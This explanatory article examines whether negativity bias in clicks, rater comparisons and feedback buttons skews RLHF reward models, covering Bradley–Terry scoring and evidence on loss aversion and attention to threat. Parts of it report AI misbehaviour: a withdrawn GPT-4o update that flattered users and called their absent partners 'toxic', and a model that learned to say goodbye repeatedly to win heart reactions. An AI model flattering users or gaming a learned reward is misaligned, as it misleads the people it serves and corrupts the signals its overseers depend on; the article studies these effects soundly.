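# Negativity bias in human responses and the reward signals learned from them

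## How human responses become a reward signal

Negativity bias is the tendency to notice, remember or weigh something bad more than something equally good. It matters for AI because developers train many systems on human responses, such as the links people click, the answer they choose out of two, and the replies they rate up or down. Developers turn these responses into a reward signal, a number or ranking that marks which of a system's outputs are better during training. If people react more strongly to bad news than to good news of the same size, the reward signal may have the same bias, and so may the system trained on it.

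The result would be a valence skew. Valence is how positive or negative a piece of content or a feeling is. A valence skew is a systematic gap between the weight a signal gives to negative or positive content and the weight people would give it on reflection. Whether the skew is negative or positive depends a good deal on the kind of response the developer collected.

Suppose a person asks whether a three-day headache is serious, and there are two possible answers, both true. The calm one explains that most such headaches are tension headaches or migraines and go away, and lists a few warning signs that call for a doctor. The alarming one opens with brain tumours and bleeding, lists the same warning signs, and adds that people have died after ignoring them. Three people might respond differently. Someone scrolling through a feed sees both answers as headlines and taps the alarming one. A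 paid rater reads both in full and picks the calm one. A chatbot user who got only the alarming answer presses thumbs-down or, far more probably, moves on without pressing anything. All of these responses can end up in training, by different routes.

### Clicks, comparisons and buttons

A tap on a headline is engagement data, a record of what people do with content, such as clicks, shares, replies and time spent. Ordinary users produce large amounts of it without setting out to judge anything. A click reflects whether a person wants to see more of something, and it comes before they have read it.

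*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta used clicks to train a language model to write ads. Facebook advertisers often test several wordings of an ad with the same picture, title and audience. For each pair of wordings, the team compared the click-through rate (clicks divided by the number of times Facebook showed the ad) and marked the wording with the higher rate as preferred. They used these pairs to train a reward model, which scores outputs in place of people, and then trained the language model to write text that the reward model scored highly. In a ten-week test with about 35,000 advertisers, those who had the new model got a click-through rate 6.7% higher than those whose tool only imitated a set of curated ads. The team used clicks because purchases, though closer to what advertisers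 want, are too rare to give a steady signal.

A preference pair built from clicks records which text won but not by how much, so a slight difference in behaviour can produce the same label as a large one before training begins. If 21 in every thousand readers click the alarming headline and 20 click the calm one, and the difference is not due to chance, the alarming headline is labelled "preferred", just as it would be at 40 to 20.

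The rater's choice is a preference comparison, in which a person sees two outputs and says which is better. Companies mostly buy these comparisons from data vendors. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes a small contract as costing around $500,000 and running for six weeks, with weekly deliveries and long written instructions for the raters. Paid raters are therefore judging which output is better by those instructions. Volunteers make the same kind of choice on Arena, a public site where visitors compare models, and ChatGPT has at times shown its users two answers side by side. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer one answer, but developers commonly reduce the mark to a win or loss. The winner only has to be better than the other answer, so both may be bad.

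Unlike someone scrolling, a rater who has to read both headache answers to the end can't choose the one with the alarming opening just because it was the only one they read.

Users of a deployed product can give feedback through buttons such as thumbs or hearts, usually after seeing a single answer. A press roughly indicates whether the answer worked for that user. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), participants readily chose the thumbs when an answer was unhelpful or irrelevant, but when it seemed potentially harmful, some looked for a way to report it instead. Most people press nothing. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that about 0.1% of Meta AI messages receive a "Love" heart. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) counted 65 explicit dislikes in 40,000 sessions with a large Chinese assistant.

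Reward models can learn from button data directly, without comparisons. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart, and labelled every reply that got none as zero. This treats a missing heart as a negative response, even when the user was content with the reply.

Meta used all of these sources in developing its AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, as Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *CharacterFlywheel*. Trained annotators' comparisons supplied the main reward. Smaller models predicted user behaviour, such as whether a person would continue the chat within ten minutes or leave a thumbs-up. The team judged new versions by engagement, measured in live tests. It decided against training directly on thumbs-ups. Users tended to give them after a concrete answer but not after a clarifying question, so a model of thumbs-ups favoured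 long-winded answers over questions. Users also gave them at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common.

### From choices to scores

Raters supply choices, and training needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that makes the odds of a choice depend on the difference between two scores. In the form that Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give it, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

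P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × [r(A) − r(B)]))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. The rationality parameter, β, represents how reliably the developer assumes people's choices follow their true preferences. When β = 0, either answer is equally likely to be chosen, and when β is very large, the answer with the higher score is chosen almost every time.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate the score difference from the raters' choices. Suppose 60 raters out of 100 prefer the calm headache answer and 40 prefer the alarming one. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the natural logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.41. With β set to 1, the calm answer scores 0.41 higher. A 90 to 10 split would imply a difference of 2.2, and an even split would imply no difference. If the developer assumes the raters are more reliable, say β = 2, the same 60 to 40 split implies a difference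 of only 0.2, because more reliable raters would have split less evenly if the difference were larger.

Only the differences between scores affect the predicted probabilities. Adding ten points to every answer changes none of them, so a score of 3 means nothing on its own. β and the size of the scores can't be estimated separately from the choices either, because the formula contains only their product. Developers mostly fix β at a constant, often by leaving it out, which sets it to 1. Horter and colleagues instead lower β for comparisons that look biased, which is one of several possible corrections.

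A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and produces a score. Training adjusts it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For a 60 to 40 split, the best fit is a predicted probability of 0.6, which again corresponds to a score difference of 0.41. The network learns patterns across many pairs instead of calculating each difference separately. If calm answers beat alarming ones by 60 to 40 across thousands of health questions, the network learns to score calm answers roughly 0.41 higher, including on questions that no rater saw.

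The formula leaves out the reason for a choice, which is a problem if raters are biased. Horter and colleagues point out that a fixed β treats every departure from true preference as random noise of the same size, even though some departures consistently lean one way. If 60 raters had picked the alarming answer because it scared them, it would have gained 0.41, the same as if they had found it better informed. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* lists what one such number has to combine: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's psychology and culture and the screen interface.

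Human responses also contain plenty of ordinary noise. When Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge the same pairs, their trained reward models matched the unanimous verdicts about 71% of the time. The same kind of model matched the verdict of one randomly chosen annotator about 60% of the time, hardly better than before training. This sort of noise mostly averages out over many comparisons, but a bias that annotators share does not.

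### Training against the score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that score highly on a reward learned from people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training loop. The developer gives the language model a prompt, has it write several responses, rates them using the reward signals, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The loop repeats many thousands of times. No person needs to look at these responses, because the reward model's scores replace those of human raters.

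Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace the optimisation techniques used in RLHF to control engineering, where the quantity to be minimised, such as energy use, is physical and has a lowest attainable value. Human preferences drift over time and depend on context, and nobody can say what the best possible score would be. RLHF nevertheless uses the same techniques to maximise a score learned from them.

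Developers therefore add a penalty that grows as the model's behaviour moves away from where it started. They usually measure that distance as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the output probabilities of the original model and the model in training, and multiply it by a weight, η. A smaller η allows more change. (Many papers, including the one by Jiang and colleagues, write this weight as β, but it is unrelated to the reliability of raters.) The penalty is needed because a reward model has learned only from the kinds of text that people judged. Its scores for very different text are unreliable, and training will push the model towards text whose scores are too high.

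Han and colleagues trained a model with a heavy weight on predicted heart reactions. People often leave a heart as a conversation winds down, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one. After training, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the model said goodbye turn after turn. This happened despite a KL penalty, which limits how far a model strays from its reference model but doesn't distinguish a flaw in the reward from a real preference.

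### Attention, flaws and complaints

"Negativity bias" can mean several things in this setting, and writers on the subject don't always keep them apart.

Negative content attracts attention. This bias is most likely to appear in engagement data, because a click registers attention and little else. If alarming headlines get more clicks, a reward based on clicks will favour alarm. This is a valence skew toward the negative if readers would not, on reflection, want the extra alarm.

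Negativity bias can also affect judgement, so that a flaw counts for more than an equal merit. Horter and colleagues connect this to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, a psychological theory in which people are more sensitive to losses than to gains of the same size, and suggest that the asymmetry may show up in raters' preferences. A rater with this bias penalizes bad answers, which are different from answers about bad things. The harsh penalty pushes the reward toward calm if the rater sees needless alarm as the flaw, and toward caution if the flaw is a missing warning sign.

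Most of the flaws that users complain about have little to do with gloom. Hong and colleagues used a language model to sort 1,000 cases of negative feedback by cause, and people checked the resulting categories. Long-winded or repetitive answers made up 34%, incomplete ones 25%, and misunderstood requests and factual errors about 11% each. A mismatch in emotional tone accounted for 2%. *WildFeedback* (2024), another collection of user conversations, also links dissatisfaction mostly to factual errors and the need for revision, and less often to style. A reward that heavily penalised these faults would mainly favour short, complete and correct answers. The evidence is limited, since Hong and colleagues removed violent and otherwise harmful conversations before sorting, and users may find some answers too long because of their warnings. Still, it gives no reason to expect that penalising flaws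 makes a model gloomier.

The remaining meaning of negativity bias is that dissatisfied people give feedback more often than satisfied ones. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) analyzed about 6,300 conversations between 372 developers and a coding assistant and found that the developers expressed negative sentiment more readily than positive. A likely reason is that users can get a better answer by complaining but gain nothing from giving praise. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) finds a similar pattern in general chat logs, where later user messages frequently contain negative feedback and positive feedback is rare.

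A surplus of complaints in such data does not by itself tilt a reward toward the negative. Suppose the calm headache answer satisfies 90% of readers and the alarming one 80%, and that 1% of satisfied readers press thumbs-up, while 5% of dissatisfied readers press thumbs-down. With 1,000 readers each, the calm answer gets 9 thumbs up and 5 down, and the alarming one gets 8 up and 10 down. Both look much worse than they are, but the extra readiness to complain lowers both by the same amount in log-odds, the scale on which the Bradley–Terry model works. The gap between them is therefore still 0.81 in log-odds, the same as the gap between the true satisfaction rates.

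Negativity bias no longer cancels out when people complain more readily about some kinds of content than about others. Nie and colleagues found something close to this. The ratio of positive to negative labels differed so much between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a reward model could score well by recognising the type of conversation and ignoring the quality of the reply. Serious harm may have the opposite effect and lead to too few negative ratings. If a badly frightened reader looks for a report form, as some participants in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* did with harmful answers, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings will understate what was wrong with the answer.

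A complaint is also a poor guide to a person's overall satisfaction. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) reports two product surveys in which positive comments indicated high satisfaction, but many highly satisfied users left negative comments, apparently hoping that somebody would fix the problem. A developer who reads each complaint as a rejection will overestimate how unhappy people are. Whether this error changes the balance between calm and alarming answers depends on which of them people complain about.

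The type of response counted affects the reward signal as much as the people who respond. Han and colleagues counted only heart reactions, and their model became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks.

### Tone, threat and hostility

"Negative content" also needs careful definition. Negative tone is gloomy or downbeat wording. Threatening content informs the reader of a danger. Hostile content attacks a person or a group. These often appear together in headlines, but any of them can occur alone. "A sudden, very severe headache needs emergency care" is threatening but neutral in tone. "Three days of this is miserable, and nothing seems to help" is negative in tone but doesn't warn of a danger. "Doctors dismiss these headaches because they can't be bothered with patients" is hostile, though a reader who feels ignored may find it comforting.

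That last combination occurs in real systems. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, whose training used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal. The company began withdrawing the update three days later because it was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI believes the thumbs data, combined with other changes, probably amplified the problem, since user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The skew toward pleasing users also led to negative content, as the model not only flattered them but validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and reinforced negative emotions.

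*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with an AI assistant, describes this pattern in a group of conversations about relationships. The assistant told users that their feelings were "valid" and called their absent partners "toxic", "narcissistic" or "cowardly". Users rarely pushed back, and the partners were not there to rate the replies.

Hostility in users' messages isn't a reliable sign of dissatisfaction either. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* used an automatic tool to score the toxicity of samples of 1,000 user messages from two large chat collections. The messages that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones.

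What a study can find therefore depends on what it counts as negative. Han and colleagues confirmed that their model was cheerful with a sentiment classifier, which measures tone. Such a classifier can detect that replies have become more cheerful but miss the negative judgment in a kind, encouraging message that calls somebody's husband a narcissist.

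## Four views on whether learned rewards overweight the negative

Most of the relevant work is about related topics, such as flattery, distressed raters or cognitive bias in general. It supports four views on whether learned rewards overweight the negative. The inheritance view is that people overweight the negative, and systems trained on their responses do the same. The signal view is that the direction of the bias depends on which kind of response the developer collects. The precaution view is that much of the extra weight on bad outcomes is right. The sceptical view is that the effect is too small or too vague to matter much compared with other distortions.

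Some of these views are compatible. The precaution view is mainly about what a reward should give weight to, so someone could accept that clicks favour alarming content and still think some of that alarm is worth having.

### The inheritance view

The argument starts from a 2001 psychology review, in which Roy Baumeister and colleagues claimed that bad events, emotions and information affect people more than good ones of equal size. They reported finding no significant area in which good was consistently stronger. In *Rethinking the Negativity Bias*, Corns (2018) treats that review as the canonical statement of the idea, but only to argue against it.

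If negativity bias is that general, people paid to rate chatbot answers have it too, and it affects which answers they choose. The reward model can't distinguish choices made out of fear from other choices, so it scores alarming material higher, and the system trained on those scores becomes skewed toward the negative.

Horter and colleagues argue for the later steps, in which systematic errors in human judgement become part of the reward model and the language models trained on it reproduce or even amplify them. One of their examples is a physician who settles on asthma early and then discounts signs of heart failure. People take such shortcuts partly because they are short of time. A language model doesn't face the same limits, so inheriting these shortcuts would bring it little benefit. The argument covers cognitive biases in general, so the premise that raters overweight the negative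 needs separate support.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, trace a bias caused by distress from the rater to the trained model. People who label violent or abusive material may also rank chatbot answers for the same vendor, and the strain of the first task could change their judgement in the second. Suppose that rested raters prefer a measured reply to an emotionally intense one 60% of the time, and strained raters only 40% of the time. If half the judgements come from strained raters, the vote splits evenly and the reward model gives the two replies equal scores. With rested raters alone, it would score the measured reply 0.41 higher. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't help, and neither does checking whether raters agree, since raters under the same strain may lean the same way.

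Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis to test and don't claim that it happened to any particular model. They predict a style of intense, immediate emotional validation, which they call "survival level emotional authenticity". Their mechanism could support the inheritance view, but the outcome they predict looks more like flattery than gloom or alarm.

Two other works supply evidence without arguing for the view. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) examines how early in a network's layers good and bad outcomes register. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' either-or judgements with their judgements on a continuous scale. Both study language models rather than the feedback used to train them, so neither can show that a negative bias came from human raters.

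### The signal view

On the signal view, whether a learned reward leans negative or positive depends on the kind of human response it was learned from. Threats and other bad news can attract clicks even from people who don't enjoy reading them, so a reward learned from clicks leans toward the negative. People rate answers by how much the answers please them, and agreement, encouragement and warmth tend to please, so a reward learned from ratings leans toward the positive. Chatbot developers rely mainly on comparisons and ratings, so flattery is the main fault to expect in a chatbot. A system trained on clicks, such as one that ranks news or writes advertisements, is more likely to be alarmist.

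Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, argue for the claim about flattery, and OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update fits their account. If raters favour answers that endorse what the user already believes, the learned reward can be higher for agreement than for correction. Light training then makes agreement more common if the starting model's agreeing answers earn more reward on average than its correcting ones. The same condition would apply to alarm if raters rewarded alarm, so the inheritance view can use this reasoning too, though the two views differ over what raters reward.

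Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, make a similar argument about tone. They had language models play the members of a chatroom and compared the results with human conversation. They argue that preference data favour emotionally positive replies, which helps make models unrealistically agreeable. Neither they nor Shapira and colleagues deal with clicks, so the half of the view that concerns clicks has to rest on separate evidence about attention.

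Arena's *Sentiment Control* and Han and colleagues' work on heart reactions give evidence about ratings but do not argue for the whole view. Arena had a language model grade the tone of chatbot replies on a five-step scale, from very negative to very positive, and estimated how tone relates to winning a vote. It warns that positive answers may also be better answers, in which case some of the apparent preference for cheerfulness is a preference for quality.

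The wording of the question raters are asked may also matter. People look for attractions when choosing which of two holidays to book, but for drawbacks when choosing which to cancel. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) apply this to raters in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. Developers usually ask raters which answer is better, which may make a reward model more sensitive to differences among positive words than among negative ones.

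### The precaution view

Christian and colleagues think that lopsidedness may be dangerous, because a reward model must be sensitive enough to harmful content to steer a language model away from harm. By this argument, the usual method of collecting comparisons may give too little weight to the negative.

A broader argument for precaution is that good and bad outcomes that look equal in size often differ in their consequences. Missing a brain haemorrhage, for example, does far more harm than an unnecessary visit to the doctor, so people who give the danger more weight are often judging well. A reward learned from them reflects this real difference, and a developer who evens out the weights will get a model that warns too little. Weight that people would endorse on reflection also falls outside the definition of a valence skew.

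Bad news may also deserve attention because it is informative. Corns discusses research on first impressions, where "liar" may count for more than "kind" because it is more informative about a person. Corns offers this as a rival explanation to negativity bias, but it also fits the precaution view, since giving more weight to the more informative fact isn't a mistake.

People who hold this view can accept that it has limits. Christian and colleagues' argument is about harmful output, and penalizing that strongly doesn't settle how often a harmless answer should mention danger. The right amount of caution also depends on the context. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, observes that people may prefer a cautious answer in a safety-critical domain and dislike one in casual conversation.

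A response can be too alarming even when the danger is real. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of news passages that could bias a reader, defines negativity bias relative to what the facts support. Its example is an economy that loses 200,000 jobs and gains 30,000. A report of "a net contraction of 170,000 positions" is negative but unbiased. A report that leads with a "catastrophic collapse" and then mentions a "modest" number of new jobs is biased. By that standard, the alarming headache answer goes too far, because it talks of deaths without adding any warning sign that the calm answer lacks.

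### The sceptical view

A sceptic can doubt either the concept of negativity bias or the size of the effect. Corns doubts the concept, arguing that psychologists have used "good", "bad" and "strong" too loosely for any result to count for or against the general claim that such a bias exists.

Apparent negativity bias in language models may also have other causes. If a model leans negative when choosing between two labels but not when answering on a scale, the question format may be responsible. A network may register bad outcomes early because words such as "rejected" and "denied" are easy to recognise without context. *Negative Before Positive* proposes this second explanation for its own measurements, as a simpler alternative to a human-like bias.

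The doubt about size begins with the fact that raters respond to many things besides quality. Developers can correct only some of these distortions, so an effect matters in proportion to its size beside the others. The distortions that researchers usually name have little to do with valence:

- *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists a preference for longer answers and a preference for fluent, confident ones even when they are wrong.
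- *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tests for length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.
- *One Bias After Another* (2026) is concerned with, among other things, reward models that favour the familiar phrasing of particular families of language models.
- LMSYS (2024), the group behind Arena, added answer length and counts of headings, bold text and lists to its Bradley–Terry calculation, to separate the influence of style on votes from the strength of the models.

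None of these works argues that negativity bias is too small to matter. The lists may omit valence only because nobody measured it. They also count more against the inheritance view than the signal view, since one of them includes sycophancy. Arena's later work included tone in the same kind of calculation as length and formatting. A sceptic needs that kind of comparison to show that valence matters less.

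### Where the views part

The inheritance view requires the human bias to be general enough to affect both how people react to a frightening headline and how a paid rater judges two long answers under written instructions. The signal view requires only that threats draw attention. If the bias turns out to be strong in attention but weak in considered judgement, the signal view becomes more plausible and the second step of the inheritance view fails.

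Click data can't show which of those two views is right, because both predict that negative content gets more clicks. A strong effect in clicks would mainly be evidence against the sceptic's view.

Ratings are a better test of the inheritance view. If raters prefer cheerful answers to gloomy ones of equal quality, the simple form of the view is wrong. Its supporters could reply that raters still have a negativity bias, which leads them to penalize gloom as a flaw, but the view would then no longer predict a gloomy system.

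A positive or negative bias in a finished model is harder to interpret because it may not come from feedback. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, suggest two possible sources of a positive bias. One is training on human preferences, which favours agreeable language. The other is ordinary text, where positive emotion words are more common than negative ones, even though bad events typically affect people more strongly than good ones. A model could therefore pick up a positive bias from its initial training text, before any rater saw its answers.

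Comparing a model before and after the later stages of training helps to separate these sources. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) make this comparison by asking for the probability that, say, a student passes an exam and, separately, that the student doesn't. The two answers should add up to 100%, and the direction of any mismatch indicates optimism or pessimism. They provide evidence but don't argue for any of the four views. If some developers' training makes models more optimistic and other developers' training makes them less so, any view that predicts one direction for all chatbots needs revising.

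The amount by which training enlarges a skew matters most to the dispute between the inheritance view and the sceptic. A slight bias in raters becomes a serious problem if training multiplies it, but remains a minor one if the KL penalty keeps it small. But amplification alone wouldn't refute the sceptic. The condition that Shapira and colleagues derive applies to long answers as much as to alarming ones, so training could enlarge the rival distortions too.

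Whether a skew is an error depends partly on values. Horter and colleagues assume that bias obscures people's true preferences, and they acknowledge that reinterpreting people's choices risks paternalism. Marks and Vollberg describe a similar dilemma for AI agents that handle money. An agent can maximise expected returns, which is rational by the textbook standard, or it can depart from that standard to match users who mind losses more than they enjoy gains. They conclude that there is no neutral way to choose between these options.

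| Point | Inheritance view | Signal view | Precaution view | Sceptical view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How general the human bias is | General, including careful judgement | Strong in attention, weaker in satisfaction | Strongest where danger is real or informative | A loose collection of different effects |
| What clicks favour | Negative content | Negative content | Useful warnings as well as empty alarm | Valence matters little beside other features |
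| What ratings favour | Negative content | Agreement and warmth | Caution where the stakes are high | Length, formatting and confidence |
| What reward models and trained models show | Skew toward the negative | Toward the positive if trained on ratings, toward the negative if trained on clicks | Possibly too little sensitivity to harm | No stable direction, or one that depends on the test |
| How much training enlarges a skew | Substantially | Substantially, in the direction of the signal | No specific prediction | Little, or no more than other distortions |
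| Whether the skew is an error | Yes | Yes, in either direction | Often not | Unclear until the terms are fixed |

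## How strong negativity bias is in people

Most claims that people overweight the negative go back to two literature reviews from 2001. The first, *Bad Is Stronger Than Good* by Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues, is the starting point of the inheritance view. They use "stronger" to mean that bad events have larger, more consistent, more varied or longer-lasting effects than good events of the same type. They accept that many good events together can outweigh a single bad one.

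Neither review is a meta-analysis, which would pool many studies into an average effect. Baumeister and colleagues thought their subject too broad for a keyword search, so they emailed a list of social psychologists, got about 100 replies and used those as starting points, looking for exceptions as they went. They say that agreement across many fields mattered more to them than the strength of the methods in any one. A search like that can show that the asymmetry appears in many areas of psychology, but not how large it usually is or how many studies looked for it and found nothing.

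The evidence that Baumeister and colleagues collected is uneven. In a 1978 study, Brickman and colleagues interviewed lottery winners and people paralyzed in accidents, about a year after the event. The winners were no happier than a comparison group, while the accident victims were less happy. But the two events may not be equally big, as Baumeister and colleagues concede. They consider diary studies more useful because these cover all the events of a day. In one such study, a bad day tended to lower people's well-being the next day, while a good day had no noticeable effect.

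The other review is Rozin and Royzman's *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, which divides the bias into four forms:

- Potency: a loss of $100 hurts more than a gain of $100 pleases.
- Steeper gradients: as an event gets closer, dread grows faster than pleasant anticipation does.
- Dominance: a mixture of good and bad seems worse than the sum of its parts.
- Differentiation: people have a richer vocabulary for bad things than for good ones.

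Rozin and Royzman consider dominance the most robust of these. In their opening example, a cockroach ruins a delicious meal by touching it, but touching a plate of cockroaches with even the most delicious food would not make them edible. They also give a numerical example. Suppose losing $100 feels as bad to someone as winning $150 feels good. If that person is still unhappy after both, the loss has counted for more when combined with the win than it did alone.

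Negativity dominance is the form of the bias most relevant to chatbot ratings, because a long answer with one mistake mixes good and bad. Rozin and Royzman quote an earlier suggestion by Kanouse and Hanson that people overweight the bad parts of a thing only when they are inseparable from the good parts. If so, the bias should be stronger when a rater judges a whole answer than when a reader chooses between two headlines.

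Rozin and Royzman also cite work suggesting that bad outweighs good only when both are strong. When both are weak, good can outweigh bad, and people treat nearly neutral things as mildly good. A rater comparing two recipes for lentil soup may therefore show no negativity bias for a reward model to learn.

### Losses and gains

Money makes it easier to compare good and bad, since a $50 loss and a $50 gain are the same number of dollars. This is why the best numbers in the field concern loss aversion, the greater sensitivity to losses that prospect theory describes. The theory measures it with a coefficient, λ. In a common version,

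value of gaining x dollars = x^α

value of losing x dollars = −λ × x^α

The exponent α is usually a little below 1, so each extra dollar matters slightly less than the one before. When λ is 1, losses and gains count equally, and when it is 2, losses count double. If α is 1 and a person gives both sides of a coin equal weight, they will risk losing $10 on a coin flip only if the possible win is more than 10 × λ dollars.

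Economists have long used a loss aversion coefficient (λ) of 2.25, the median from a 1992 experiment in which 25 graduate students chose between lotteries with no real money at stake. Three meta-analyses have since produced lower averages. The largest is Brown, Imai and colleagues' *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (2024), and their 2021 working paper describes the other two.

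| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Average λ | Win needed to risk $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walasek and colleagues (2018) | 19 estimates from published gambling experiments, recalculated from the raw data | 1.31 | $13.10 |
| Neumann and Böckenholt (2014) | 109 estimates from 33 studies of consumers choosing brands | 1.49 to 1.73 | $14.90 to $17.30 |
| Brown and colleagues (2024) | 607 estimates from 150 articles in several disciplines | 1.955 | $19.55 |

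The plausible averages in the last of these span a narrow range, from 1.82 to 2.10, but the individual estimates vary widely. In the working paper they run from 0.04 to over 23, with half of them between 1.34 and 2.38. About 94% are above 1, so there is little doubt about the direction. The study features that Brown and colleagues recorded, such as the type of reward and the continent, explain only 14% of the variation.

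Means also exaggerate typical loss aversion, because a few people are extremely loss averse. Where researchers reported both figures for the same participants, the means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71. The median is probably the better guide for preference comparisons, because a rater who minds losses ten times as much as gains still makes only one choice per pair.

There are some signs of publication bias, but not enough to account for the effect. Large, imprecise estimates are more common than small, imprecise ones. This can happen when disappointing results go unpublished, but also because λ can't fall below zero and has no upper limit. Unpublished papers gave values of roughly 1.7, about 0.27 lower than published ones, and that difference could be due to chance.

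A more serious complication is that many experiments offer larger gains than losses, which can produce apparent loss aversion. Walasek and Stewart found it when gains went up to $40 and losses only to $20, but it disappeared when both had the same range. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, retested experiments by Mrkva and colleagues in which loss aversion had appeared even for small amounts. They got the same result with the original design. They then made gains and losses the same size and showed them in random order, in five studies with 2,001 people, and found no loss aversion for small amounts. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records the outcome as mixed, which seems fair, since the original finding held up under its own conditions.

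Raters have even less at stake than those participants, since they lose nothing whichever headache answer they pick. Loss aversion describes how people treat outcomes that will happen to them, and none of these meta-analyses tests whether it also affects how people judge text about somebody else's symptoms. Horter and colleagues reasonably suggest that it appears in preference data, but a λ of about 2 in gambles is no reason to expect raters to give a flaw twice the weight of a comparable strength.

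### Attention to threat

If people click on bad news because it draws their attention, laboratory studies of attention should also find a bias toward negative material. A common test is the dot-probe task, in which two pictures or words, one threatening and one neutral, appear briefly on a screen. A target then replaces one of them, and the participant responds to it as quickly as possible. Faster responses when the target replaces the threatening item suggest that the participant was already attending to that item.

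*Threat-related attentional bias in anxious and nonanxious individuals* (Bar-Haim, Lamy and colleagues, 2007) pooled 172 studies that used this task and similar ones. Anxious people showed a bias toward threat of 0.45 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect, and people who were not anxious showed none. This counts against the claim that negative material attracts everybody's attention, and later work has weakened even the finding about anxious people.

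Kruijt, Parsons and Fox (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Bias at Baseline in RCTs of Attention Bias Modification*, noted that the dot-probe evidence on people with diagnosed anxiety disorders came from groups averaging fewer than 20 patients. They instead pooled measurements from 1,005 patients in 13 trials of a treatment meant to reduce attention bias toward threat, all taken before treatment began. On average, the patients responded 1.8 milliseconds faster when the target replaced the threat, with a plausible range from 0.6 milliseconds slower to 4.3 faster, so the bias may well be zero. Publication bias is less of a worry than usual because a trial's starting measurements don't affect whether it can be published.

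The null result is also limited because the trials had no healthy comparison group. *Attentional bias towards negative stimuli in healthy individuals* notes that they all showed the pictures or words for half a second, so they would have missed a bias that takes longer to develop. The task itself may also be at fault. *Behavioral and ERP measures of attentional bias to threat* (Kappenman, Farrens and colleagues, 2014) describes its reaction times as unreliable within and between sessions. Recordings of electrical activity in the brain during the same task show substantial orienting to threat, so people may notice threats quickly without this affecting how fast they press a button.

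An average near zero can also result from opposite reactions that cancel out. In *Dynamics of Attentional Bias to Threat in Anxious Adults*, Zvielli, Bernstein and Koster (2014) tested 106 anxious people with pictures of angry faces, attacking dogs, snakes, weapons and violent scenes. About a third attended toward threats and a fifth away from them. Another third attended toward some kinds of threat and away from others.

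Pleasant things also attract attention. *Attentional Bias for Positive Emotional Stimuli* (Pool, Brosch and colleagues, 2016) combined 243 studies of 9,120 healthy people and found a bias toward positive over neutral images of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The bias was larger when the image related to something the person cared about at the time, such as food for someone hungry, and it varied with how arousing the image was. A smaller meta-analysis by Murphy and Isaacowitz (2008), mostly of younger adults, found a bias toward both positive and negative material. Both analyses made comparisons with neutral material, so neither shows that positive material attracts more attention than negative material. They do suggest that attention depends partly on arousal and personal relevance, which both a frightening headline and news of a pay rise have.

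### First impulses and final choices

A much broader meta-analysis by Joseph and colleagues, covering 874 samples and 53,509 people, consistently found a negativity bias. *Implicit Negativity Bias Leads to Greater Loss Aversion and Learning during Decision-Making* (Molins, Martínez-Tomás and Serrano, 2022) cites it along with a review by Kauschke and colleagues, who concluded that the bias doesn't always appear and sometimes reverses, especially in children. Molins and colleagues consider negativity the more widespread pattern, but say it varies with age, task and type of material.

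Molins and colleagues' own experiment suggests one reason for the variation. They showed 69 students photographs of faces, including surprised ones, which can look either pleased or alarmed. The students clicked a button to classify each face as positive or negative, while software recorded the path of the mouse. Their final choices showed no negativity bias. In 32 trials with surprised faces, they chose "positive" about 17 times and "negative" about 15 times. But the mouse swerved toward the other button about twice as far when they chose "positive" as when they chose "negative". Molins and colleagues interpret this as a negative first impulse that the students then corrected.

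The same students took a test of loss aversion. Those whose mouse swerved more toward "negative" before they chose "positive" had an average loss aversion (λ) of 2.99, compared with 2.24 for the rest. The students' final choices didn't predict loss aversion, and neither did the path of the mouse when they chose "negative". The connection is tentative because only one of the three measures predicted loss aversion, in a sample of 69.

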